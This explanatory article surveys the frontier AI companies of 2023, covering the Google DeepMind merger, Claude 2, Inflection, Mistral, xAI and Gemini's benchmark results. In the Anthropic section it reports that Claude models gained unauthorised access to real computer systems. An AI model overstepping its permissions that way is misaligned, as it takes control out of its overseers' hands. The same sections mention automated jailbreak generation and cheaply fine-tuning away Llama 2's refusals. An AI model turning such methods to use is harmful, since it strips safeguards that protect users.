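# The frontier AI companies in 2023: the Google DeepMind merger, Claude 2, xAI, Inflection, Mistral and Gemini

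## Why did Google merge its two AI labs in April 2023?

Google DeepMind is the division of Google that builds its most capable artificial intelligence. Google formed it on 20 April 2023 by merging two research groups that had worked largely apart for nine years, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. Both were frontier labs, meaning companies or research units that build AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

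By 2023 the models at that frontier were large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training the network receives some text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next, and the process repeats over hundreds of billions of pieces. The finished model writes by producing one piece, adding it to the text and starting again. A further round of training, on examples and ratings from people, turns the model into a chatbot that answers questions. Researchers had found that such models improve fairly steadily with more data and computing power, so a lab's supply of chips, and its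 willingness to devote them to a single model, came to matter a great deal.

### The field in early 2023

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Little in the underlying method was new, and Google had comparable systems in-house. But anyone could use ChatGPT for free, and analysts estimated that about 100 million people did so within roughly two months. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that could take images as well as text and passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers.

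Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his history of DeepMind, that AI companies were cautious about releasing new models until ChatGPT. According to Mallaby, OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Five months after ChatGPT's release, around the time of the merger, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

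Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's computing. It announced a new multi-year investment in January 2023, which the press reported as $10 billion, and in February it built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. This put it in more direct competition with Google's search business, which earns Google most of its money. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the same month. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, had a chatbot called Claude. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had released a language model to researchers. Google was behind even though it had more AI researchers, in two separate labs, than any of these companies.

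### Two labs with different habits

Google Brain belonged to Google Research, the company's general research arm. Its best-known invention is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Earlier designs worked through a sentence in order, whereas a transformer relates every word in a passage directly to every other word. This suits chips that do many calculations at once and makes training on enormous amounts of text practical. Davey Alba and Julia Love reported in Bloomberg's *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (2023) that technology from Google Research powered OpenAI's ChatGPT as well as Google's own Bard.

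Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with a different aim, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Its most famous systems were AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and later brought Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. Alba and Love wrote that people inside Google tended to see DeepMind as working on ideas that might never be used directly in the company's products.

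The labs were also managed differently. A former senior engineer told WIRED, in an article quoted by the newsletter 94040 in *Google*, that Jeff Dean, who oversaw Brain, "let people do their thing", while DeepMind "felt like an army". The article credits Brain with practical work such as completing sentences in Gmail and interpreting vague searches. DeepMind had taken a different direction for some years. Mallaby reports that Hassabis and colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force without intelligence, and around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how far brute force would go.

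### DeepMind's attempt to put AGI under outside oversight

DeepMind had also spent years trying to loosen Google's hold on it, and without that history the merger looks like a routine reorganisation.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Next Web puts the price at £400 million (roughly $650 million at the time), while Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* gives $500 million. Facebook had offered more, but Hassabis preferred Google, mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The founders also wanted a say in what became of AGI, and press reports at the time described an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Hassabis hoped at that point that the best researchers would gather in a single careful project, something like the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would have to race.

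Mallaby tells what followed in the book and in an extract that the magazine *Colossus* published. The safety board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk was there, and so was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Both listened to DeepMind's plans. Before the end of the year both were backing a new rival, OpenAI. Hassabis felt that they had come as guests and used what they heard against their hosts, and the board lapsed after that one meeting. It is a discouraging start for the idea of outside oversight, since the outsiders with enough knowledge and standing to serve on such a board were also the people best placed to start a competitor. (Musk did so again in 2023, with xAI.)

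DeepMind's leaders next proposed a more formal arrangement, a nine-member board with authority over AGI. It would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company since 2015) and three independents, so neither side could have won a disputed vote without at least two of the independents. This would have taken real power from Alphabet, because a parent company can ordinarily instruct a subsidiary as it likes.

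Alphabet had a reason to agree because the founders and their staff might leave, and Hoffman made this more believable by offering $1 billion. By 2018 the two sides had got as far as a term sheet (an outline of a deal that lawyers later turn into a contract) with $15 billion of funding for DeepMind. Hoffman's offer was enormous for one person but only a fifteenth of that amount, so DeepMind could threaten to leave but would still need a very rich partner.

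Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021 without a contract, according to Ajay Pal Singh's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* story in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). The options DeepMind's managers had proposed included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, but they got neither. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

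### The merger of 20 April 2023

Alphabet had listed DeepMind in its accounts among its "Other Bets", the category for investments with less immediate impact. In February 2023, two months before the merger, Alba and Love noted, Alphabet announced that it would count DeepMind in its corporate costs from that year on, because other parts of the business now used the technology. This was an accounting change, but it meant that Alphabet no longer presented DeepMind as a separate, long-term investment.

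Google published two staff messages on 20 April. The first was *Google DeepMind*, by Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Hassabis. In it, Pichai named Hassabis head of the combined unit, in charge of Google's "most capable and responsible general AI systems". Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and serving both the new unit and what remained of Google Research. His first project was a series of powerful models that could handle several kinds of input, which became Gemini. James Manyika, until then responsible for technology and society, took over Google Research, which kept its work on privacy, quantum computing, health and responsible AI.

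Pichai called Dean's new post "elevated", but two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be accurate. The new structure favoured DeepMind, which kept its name and its chief executive. Zoubin Ghahramani, who came from Brain, would report to DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu.

The second message was a memo to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, in which Hassabis (2023) wrote that building more general AI "safely and responsibly" meant solving very hard problems. "For that, we need to work with greater speed", he wrote, adding that better collaboration and simpler decision-making would also help. He presents speed and safety as goals that go together and never raises the possibility that they might conflict. He also announces a Scientific Board to oversee "research progress and direction".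 Kavukcuoglu would lead it, and five Google insiders, including Hassabis and Dean, would choose its members from different parts of the organisation. The memo doesn't give the board a duty to judge whether a system is safe, or a seat to anyone from outside. Unlike the nine-member board of the earlier talks, this one was made for running research.

The press and the participants stress different reasons for the merger. Alba and Love presented it as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind, a day after Bloomberg had reported on workers' unease at rushed AI products. Dean gave a more technical explanation in a 2026 interview, which The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Dean recalled writing a half-page memo arguing that it was silly to divide Google's people and computing power among separate efforts to build general-purpose models. Brain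 had a family of language models named PaLM, and DeepMind had its own programme. Splitting computing power this way mattered because two half-sized training runs are not equivalent to one large one. Kavukcuoglu similarly said that AI research used to resemble academic exploration, where a team's organisation mattered little, but had come to depend on large, focused operations.

These explanations are broadly compatible. Google had tolerated the waste Dean described for years, but it became more damaging in the winter of 2022. The dates also suggest that the merger formalized work already under way, since Oriol Vinyals, another of the project's leaders, put the start of Gemini in early 2023, and Hassabis mentioned months of coordination in his memo. A year later, in Google's *Building for our AI future*, Pichai credited the merger with speeding up Gemini. His claim is plausible, though he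 had ordered the merger and so had reason to defend it.

### Did the merger remove a safeguard?

Silicon UK suggested at the time that the merger might end DeepMind's independence. On this reading, the lab's distance from Google had allowed it to be more cautious. A research group with its own management and budget, and no product to ship, can take its time over a dangerous result or decline to hand it over. Once the same group has to supply the models for Search and a chatbot, every delay has a commercial cost, which its bosses bear.

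This is partly right, but the timing is off. DeepMind lost its best chance of binding independence in 2021, two years before the merger and well before ChatGPT. In April 2023 it lost informal independence, which came from being separate, from habit and from having some room to say no. Mallaby gives another reason for doubt, as he leans towards the view that a race between the labs was inevitable. After consumers took to ChatGPT, he writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". A nine-member board could have slowed DeepMind, but it would have had no power over OpenAI.

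Hassabis later concluded that an oversight structure would have failed anyway, and that a trusted leader inside Google can do more for safety than a charter could. In his view, the effort that went into negotiating without trust would have been better spent building it. "Safety isn't about governance structures", he has said. OpenAI's history offers some support for this view. Its non-profit board had the kind of legal authority that DeepMind had wanted, and used it in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees and investors revolted, and Altman was back within five days.

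This view is also convenient for Hassabis, who lost the negotiation and then got the bigger job. And it makes safety depend on how well he gets on with the people above him. That is a concern because Mallaby's book records tension between him and Pichai around 2017, when Pichai seemed to grasp the possible scale of AI less well than Google's founders did. This kind of influence is also hard to check from outside, because when it works, the bad decision is never made and nobody hears about it.

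Military use is the hard case the public has seen most clearly. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build weapons or surveillance technology. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, which cited global competition for AI leadership, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. In 2026 Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent it, and said Google had conceded that it could not veto how the military used its models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Turner then resigned and described his campaign in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. More than 250 colleagues had signed a petition asking Dean to fight the deal. Turner had also proposed a review body headed by Dean, and finally wrote to Hassabis directly. According to the version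 posted under the name turntrout, Hassabis told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff, who did not act on it before Google signed. Hassabis maintains that the lab's principles have not changed, which Turner thinks is plainly untrue.

Turner is a party to the dispute, and nobody outside knows what Hassabis said to Pichai in private. But this was a chance for influence inside Google to prove more effective than formal oversight, and the contract went through. The episode doesn't show that independence works better, either. OpenAI and xAI, neither a Google subsidiary, accepted similar terms, Fortune noted, and Anthropic was the only AI lab to refuse. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A board with three independent members might well have approved Google's contract too, though it would have had to vote on it.

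Another weakness of relying on a person is that people change jobs. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a set of staff messages from Pichai and Hassabis that Google published, Hassabis presented the move as a way to gain time for the larger questions about AGI, which he believes is close. Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive, as Beatrice Nolan pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Dean left the company the same day. Hassabis may keep his influence with Pichai, or even gain more, but other people now have the authority to hold back a model.

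Hassabis still supports some outside oversight. Three weeks before the change of jobs, in the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for a standards body that would test the most capable models and could, if things became serious enough, coordinate a slowdown among the labs. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a government regulator. Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). This proposal can be reconciled with the earlier remark about governance, because a board inside one company restrains only that company, while a common body would restrain its rivals too. It is harder to reconcile with the broader claim that safety is not a matter of structures.

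Suleyman, who had pressed Google harder than any other DeepMind leader for an ethics and safety board, kept more faith in company law. After leaving Google in 2022, he set up his next company, Inflection, as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit. In his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), he describes the failed talks with Google and still argues for writing such duties into AI companies' constitutions, though he doesn't claim that the legal form is enough by itself.

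## Which companies joined or rose in 2023, and what did each want?

Four young companies, Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral and xAI, set out to rival Google and OpenAI in 2023. Many of their founders had come from the older labs and disliked something about how those labs worked, but they disagreed with one another about what was wrong and how dangerous the technology was.

### Anthropic

The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, thought advanced AI might end in catastrophe but built it anyway. Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) is their fullest explanation from the period. It predicts that AI may matter as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade. It also says that nobody knows how to make very powerful systems behave well reliably, and that competition could push companies or countries into deploying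 systems they can't trust.

Despite these concerns, Anthropic argues that useful safety research needs the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Anthropic's own Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers according to a written list of principles. Researchers also have to test whether a method still works as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing proof will probably have to come from someone who has one.

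The essay concedes that this creates a difficult trade-off, because a safety-minded lab may speed up what it fears. Anthropic could point to one case of restraint. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research, then began releasing it once publicly available models had narrowed the gap. The delay probably lost Anthropic the lead that ChatGPT took. If Mallaby is right that a rumour of an Anthropic launch was enough to hurry OpenAI, the delay did not obviously slow anyone down.

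In *Anthropic*, a page of his public reading notes, Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because it hardly discusses incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster, and that a company that says it will resist such pressure owes readers a reason to believe it. He also asked why other labs would take up Anthropic's safety work. The first objection is harder to answer, because a lab that must stay near a moving frontier has to raise more money for each new model, and investors want to hear about winning. An Anthropic pitch document that the press obtained in April 2023 made a forecast that may have been honest but was also an argument for racing. It predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch.

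Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, along with claude.ai, a public website for people in the US and UK. Until then it had mostly sold Claude to businesses. The site also gave the public a context window of 100,000 tokens, which Anthropic had introduced for business customers in May. The context window is the number of tokens, or words and pieces of words, that a model can take into account at once, including the user's text and its own reply. A hundred thousand tokens come to about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. In *12th July 2023*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reports uploading a file of 34,000 tokens and getting what he called a workable summary.

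Anthropic trained Claude 2 to handle 200,000 tokens but made only 100,000 available at launch. A long context window is less useful if the model overlooks part of the text. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, released with an update in November 2023, acknowledges that models sometimes missed information in the middle of a long text.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), made the best-known safety claim about the model, that it was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3. This probably means that the rate of harmful answers fell by about half, but the announcement gives no rates. People often repeat the claim as "gave harmless answers twice as often", which can't be literally true if Claude 1.3 already answered harmlessly more than half the time. Anthropic chose the prompts and scored the answers itself, running both models on a large internal set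 of harmful prompts and using an automated test whose results it regularly checked by hand.

The model card, which sets out a model's purpose, test results and limits, was more concrete. Anthropic tried 328 prompts, including known jailbreaks (wordings that get round a model's safety training), and an automatic scorer rated Claude 2's answer as more harmful than a flat refusal in four cases. Staff read those four answers and thought three were harmless. In the fourth case, the jailbreak worked about half the time. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test, and the test can't cover attacks that nobody has yet invented. Within weeks, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published a way of generating jailbreaks automatically. Their attacks succeeded on about 2% of harmful requests to Claude 2, against more than 80% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5,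 which makes Anthropic's claim on this point look sound.

Anthropic tested Claude 2's honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. It tested bias with BBQ, which asks questions about short passages describing people from different social groups and measures how often a model gives a stereotyped answer when the passage doesn't give the answer. Claude 2 showed less bias than a version of Claude trained only to be helpful, but it did worse on questions where the passage did give the answer, partly because it declined to reply. For Claude 2.1, Anthropic added 150 factual questions, many of them too obscure for a model to answer, and scored "I'm not sure" differently from a wrong answer. Claude 2.1 responded that it was unsure significantly more often than Claude 2.

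Anthropic needed far more money to train its next models. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, starting with $1.25 billion, and Anthropic agreed to make Amazon its main cloud provider and to train models on Amazon's chips. In October Google committed up to $2 billion, reportedly paying $500 million upfront. Neither investor took control, but both sold computing power and were building their own models. Anthropic, which existed partly out of worry about Big Tech's AI race, now depended on two of the companies in it.

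By late 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading frontier AI companies. Its models were also producing some of the failures it had said it needed large models to study. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

### Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, started Inflection in early 2022 with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, a DeepMind researcher. Its chatbot, Pi, came out in May 2023. Suleyman wanted it to be a kind, patient companion, and it did much less than its rivals. He designed it to listen and converse well, and left out the ability to write reports or software code (Shin and Kahn, 2023, *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn*).

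That narrowness gave people fewer ways to misuse Pi, but Inflection's plans were not as narrow as its product. In June 2023 the company raised $1.3 billion, which brought its total funding to $1.525 billion and, according to VentureBeat, its valuation to $4 billion. It announced that it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s, Nvidia's best AI chips, with Nvidia and the computing company CoreWeave, and called it the largest AI cluster in the world. Meta's cluster had 16,000 chips. Suleyman, who had spent years trying to put AGI under an ethics board, said the cluster would let Inflection train models at least ten times larger than GPT-4.

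Inflection's investors had mixed interests. Nvidia also supplied its chips, and Microsoft supplied cloud computing while being the main backer of OpenAI. Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn* reported that Suleyman said most of the round would go on the cluster, so much of the money was bound to return to Nvidia as sales. Hassabis had invested in Inflection's first round, a year before he was running Google's competing effort.

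In November 2023 the company announced Inflection-2, which it had trained on 5,000 H100s and ranked second only to GPT-4. The venture effectively ended in March 2024, when Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff to form a new consumer AI division under Suleyman. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Britain's competition regulator decided that the deal counted as a merger, then cleared it.

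Suleyman had made Inflection a public benefit corporation as a safeguard, but that legal form binds only a company's directors, not employees who resign or the firm that hires them. Microsoft therefore gained most of what made Inflection a frontier lab without being bound by its charter. The remaining company turned to selling AI to businesses and stopped competing to build the most capable models.

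### Mistral

Mistral's founders worried more about who would control AI than about where it was heading. Arthur Mensch had spent nearly three years at DeepMind. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where Lample helped create LLaMA, the language model Meta gave to researchers in February 2023. According to Contrary Research, the three had been talking since 2021 about their frustration with the industry's growing secrecy. They founded the company in Paris in April 2023.

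Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, when it was four weeks old. The Irish Times' *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push* (2023) described it as Europe's largest ever seed round, the first money a start-up raises from investors. The round valued Mistral at €240 million, including the new cash. The company had no product, and its first employees had started work only days before. It offered investors three people who knew how to train large models, which few people anywhere could do, and the promise of a European alternative to the American labs.

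Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September. It had about 7 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good home computer, and its weights were open, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters, run them and change them. Mixtral came in December. Each of its layers contains eight sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks two of them for each token. The model holds about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token, so it runs about as fast as a much smaller model. A second funding round that month valued Mistral at nearly $2 billion, according to École Polytechnique, Mensch's old university.

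Supporters of open weights argue that openness is itself a safety policy. Outside researchers can examine a model directly instead of relying on its maker's account, and can find and fix faults the maker missed. Hospitals and governments can run it on their own machines without sending data to a foreign company. Openness also spreads power, which matters to anyone who fears a few companies controlling AGI more than misuse by strangers. Mistral similarly describes its purpose as putting frontier AI in everyone's hands and returning control to users. Mensch wanted governments to regulate the products people build with models and leave the models largely alone.

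The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. OpenAI or Anthropic can block a user or patch a model after discovering a new danger, but a developer of open weights can't change the copies people have already downloaded. People can also remove a model's safety training. In the autumn of 2023, researchers removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of extra training. Mistral said openly that the chat version of Mistral 7B had no moderation mechanisms, and invited users to help develop some.

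Much of the disagreement over releasing weights is about how much a given model adds to what a malicious person could already do. Mistral 7B added very little, since it was far weaker than GPT-4 and much of what it could explain was on the web, so its release was defensible. But this defence depends on the model being weak, and Mistral's stated ambition was to be at the frontier. A company that always publishes its weights would also publish those of a dangerous model, so a sensible policy needs a test for when to withhold them, and Mistral had not published one.

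When Mistral did withhold a model's weights, the reason seems to have been commercial. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large, then its strongest model, as a paid service with closed weights. It has since released some models openly and kept others closed. A later flagship, Mistral Large 3, came out with open weights in December 2025. Investors valued the company at almost €6 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), and at €11.7 billion in September 2025, when ASML, the Dutch maker of chip equipment, led a funding round. Mistral has become Europe's best-known AI developer, though the American labs have stayed well ahead of it.

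### xAI

Elon Musk had been warning about AI for longer than almost anyone in business. His warnings go back to 2014, when he said that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon" (Pastis, 2023). He helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and by May 2023 was calling himself "a huge idiot" for leaving before it took off.

On 9 March 2023 Musk registered a company named X.AI in Nevada. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that he was its only listed director. Later that month he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused (Fortune, 2023). The filing came to light only in April, so people who saw his name on the letter didn't know he had just founded an AI company.

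Musk announced xAI on 12 July, with the mission to "understand the true nature of the universe". The website listed Musk and eleven other men, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). The best known of the eleven was Jimmy Ba, co-author of Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's parameters during training. Musk had reportedly bought thousands of Nvidia processors by April, and a regulatory filing in December showed that xAI had raised about $135 million of a planned $1 billion. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, would advise the company, though an adviser can't stop a release. That spring, his organisation had published a warning about extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind signed.

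Musk also had a theory of AI safety. In a public conversation on the evening of the launch, covered in NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, he said he would make his AI "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He reasoned that such a system would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". He preferred this to programming morality into the system, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use, and explicit moral rules might be flipped into their opposite.

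The worry about whose morality an AI would follow is fair, and every lab that trains a chatbot to refuse requests faces it. But humans would get little protection from being interesting to an AI. Biologists find mice interesting and keep them in cages, and a curious machine might learn more by experimenting on people than by leaving them alone. It might also learn as much from a few thousand humans as from eight billion. Musk also did not explain how to give a neural network curiosity as a lasting goal, and the same problem is unsolved for kindness.

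Reid Hoffman criticized Musk on the day of the launch. "I look a little bit askance" at signing a call for a pause while speeding up your own effort, he told Metz and McBride. Hoffman was not neutral, since he had co-founded Inflection. In June, Musk had told a conference in Paris, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", but said he wanted his view on record, according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. In July he added that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to build it in a good way.

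This argument is consistent, since a person can want everyone to stop and still prefer taking part to leaving the field to others. Anthropic's essay makes a somewhat similar argument. It is less convincing as a defence of Musk's conduct in March. A pause on systems stronger than GPT-4 would not have slowed xAI, which had no model, and would have given it six months to catch up. That doesn't prove he signed for that reason, and his earlier warnings suggest that his fear was real. But readers of the letter needed to know about the company to judge his signature properly. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about this in court in 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to a live account of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*.

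xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, to a small group of users in early November 2023. It could draw on current posts on X, formerly Twitter, which Musk owned, and xAI advertised its willingness to answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots refused. In practice, then, truth-seeking partly meant refusing less. The company described Grok as an early product of two months' training. In March 2024 it published the weights of the underlying model, Grok-1, but by the time of the trial it had not opened its newest models, as Piedmont Exedra reported.

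xAI was later criticized over safety. In January 2026, after users had Grok edit pictures of real people to put them in bikinis, X stopped it from doing so. In the spring, two former OpenAI employees and several safety groups wrote to investors that xAI's poor safety record was a financial risk, according to Encode. Fortune (2026) reported that Ba, who by then led research and safety, had left in February. By the end of March, all eleven of Musk's co-founders were gone. Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer tried to raise the danger of human extinction at the trial, the judge found it ironic that Musk was "creating a company that's in the exact same space".

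xAI no longer exists as a separate company. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and in May Musk folded it into the rocket company under the name SpaceXAI. Headlines collected in DoNews' *xAI* also record a deal to share the computing power of more than 220,000 chips with Anthropic, ten times as many as Inflection had planned for its record cluster three years before.

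## What was Gemini, and did it catch up with GPT-4?

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, almost nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Gemini was the first big model from the merged Google DeepMind. In Google's own tests, the largest version was about level with GPT-4 on text and somewhat ahead of it on images. But the public could not use that version until February 2024, and the one they got in December was closer to the older GPT-3.5.

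### What Google built

Gemini 1.0 came in three sizes. Ultra was the largest, Pro was cheaper and quicker to run, and Nano was small enough for a phone. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) announced that Bard would run on Pro from that day, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories. Britain had to wait until 21 December, according to *Google rolls out upgrade to AI chatbot Bard across UK* (Williams, 2023). Nano went into Google's Pixel 8 Pro phone, where it summarised recordings. Semafor's *Google takes on OpenAI with release of Gemini model* reported that Google gave parameter counts only for the two versions of Nano, 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion, and declined to reveal the size of the larger models.

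Gemini was multimodal, meaning it could take in several kinds of material. Developers had usually built such systems by training separate parts for text and images and then joining them, but Google trained Gemini on text, images, audio and video together from the start. The model received all of these as one sequence, so a user could put a photograph in the middle of a question. Video went in as a series of still frames, and audio as sound features rather than a transcript, which preserved details such as tone. It was uncertain beforehand whether such a general model would match models built for a single job. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), the technical report Google published at the launch, concluded that it did. In one example, Gemini read a photograph of a student's handwritten physics homework about a skier on a slope, found the step where the student went wrong and worked out the right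 answer.

Google trained Ultra on its own chips, called TPUs, in several data centres at once. The chips were in groups of 4,096. Each group held a copy of the model, split across its chips, and trained on different data, while Google used its network to keep the copies in step. Hardware breaks down often at that scale. Sometimes a chip returns a wrong number without any error message, and the team expected a fault of this kind to disturb training every week or two. They kept spare copies of the model's state in the memory of working machines so that they could restart quickly after a breakdown. This and other changes raised the share of time spent on useful training from 85% to 97%.

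This was the kind of large joint effort Jeff Dean had argued for. It also made Google less dependent on Nvidia, whose chips Inflection and xAI were buying by the thousand.

### The 90% score

Google's main claim was that Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, with a score of 90.0%. MMLU was the most quoted test of language models in 2023. It is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and mathematics. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

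A model's score depends a good deal on how the tester asks the questions. The usual method in 2023 was "5-shot" prompting, in which the tester shows the model five questions with their correct answers, then the real question, and the model answers straight away. By this method, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Ultra scored 83.7%.

The 90% came from a more elaborate procedure, which Google labelled "CoT@32". CoT stands for chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. There is some randomness in how a model picks its words, so the same question can produce different reasoning and a different answer each time. Google's procedure had four steps:

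1. The model answers the question 32 times, with reasoning.
2. The tester counts how many of the 32 attempts gave the most common answer.
3. If that share is above a threshold, the most common answer counts.
4. If it is below the threshold, the tester ignores all 32 and uses the answer the model gives directly, without reasoning.

Google chose the threshold for each model separately, using a set of questions separate from the exam. It also ran the procedure on GPT-4, which scored 87.29%, compared with 90.04% for Ultra.

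An appendix to *Gemini* breaks the result down further, and is more revealing than the headline:

| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, direct answer (GPT-4 figure from OpenAI) | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Direct answer, both models run by Google | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 reasoned answers, no fallback | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned answers, with fallback (CoT@32) | 90.0% | 87.3% |

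Ultra leads only in the last row. Reasoning alone added just one point to its direct score, and the fallback added another five. So when Ultra's 32 attempts disagreed, reasoning often led to a wrong answer where answering directly would have given the right one. GPT-4 gained three points from reasoning and nothing more from the fallback.

The comparison under CoT@32 is fair in that both models went through the same procedure, each with its own best threshold. It shows that Ultra got more questions right than GPT-4 when each model generated 33 answers per question. Using extra computing power to answer a question later became a standard way to improve models, so the comparison had some value. But Google devised the procedure, and it happened to suit Google's model. The first three rows are a better guide for ordinary users, who ask a question once, and they show GPT-4 level with Ultra or slightly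 ahead.

Google also compared scores from different testing methods. The main text of the technical report compares Ultra's 90.04% with a previous best of 86.4%, which is GPT-4's score with five examples. This makes the gap look like 3.6 points, but it was under 3 when GPT-4 was tested by the same method as Ultra.

The claim that Ultra outperformed human experts is weaker still. The exam's creators estimated expert performance at 89.8%, and Ultra beat that by about a quarter of a percentage point, or some 34 of roughly 14,000 questions. A different selection of questions could easily have put the experts ahead.

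### The other scores

Google reported that Ultra beat the previous best result on 30 of 32 benchmarks, or standard tests. Many of its leads over GPT-4 on text benchmarks were tiny. Ultra scored 53.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 52.9% for GPT-4, and 83.6% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 83.1%.

Ultra's lead looked clearer in programming. On HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short programs, Ultra scored 74.4% and GPT-4 67.0%. But the HumanEval problems had been on the web for years, and a model may have seen the answers in training. Google therefore wrote a new test, Natural2Code, and kept it off the web. Ultra led by only one point on that test, 74.9% to 73.9%. Leaked answers may not fully explain the smaller gap, because the 67.0% was a figure OpenAI had published earlier, whereas Google did its own testing of GPT-4 on Natural2Code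 in November.

The Gemini team were open about how easily such scores can change. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage, Ultra scored 87.8% against GPT-4's 95.3%. After a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to the test, Ultra's score rose to 96.0%. The team reported the lower figure as the official one and called for better tests with no leaked data. That was to their credit, but the size of the jump is a reason to be wary of any lead of a point or two, including Google's own.

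Ultra had a firmer lead on images. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about pictures and diagrams, it scored 59.4% on the first attempt, against 56.8% for the version of GPT-4 that reads images. GPT-4 still did better on the business and science questions.

The technical report also brings together MMLU scores for most of the year's rival models:

| Model | Developer | Five examples, direct answer | With written reasoning |
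|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 86.4% | 87.29% (32 attempts) |
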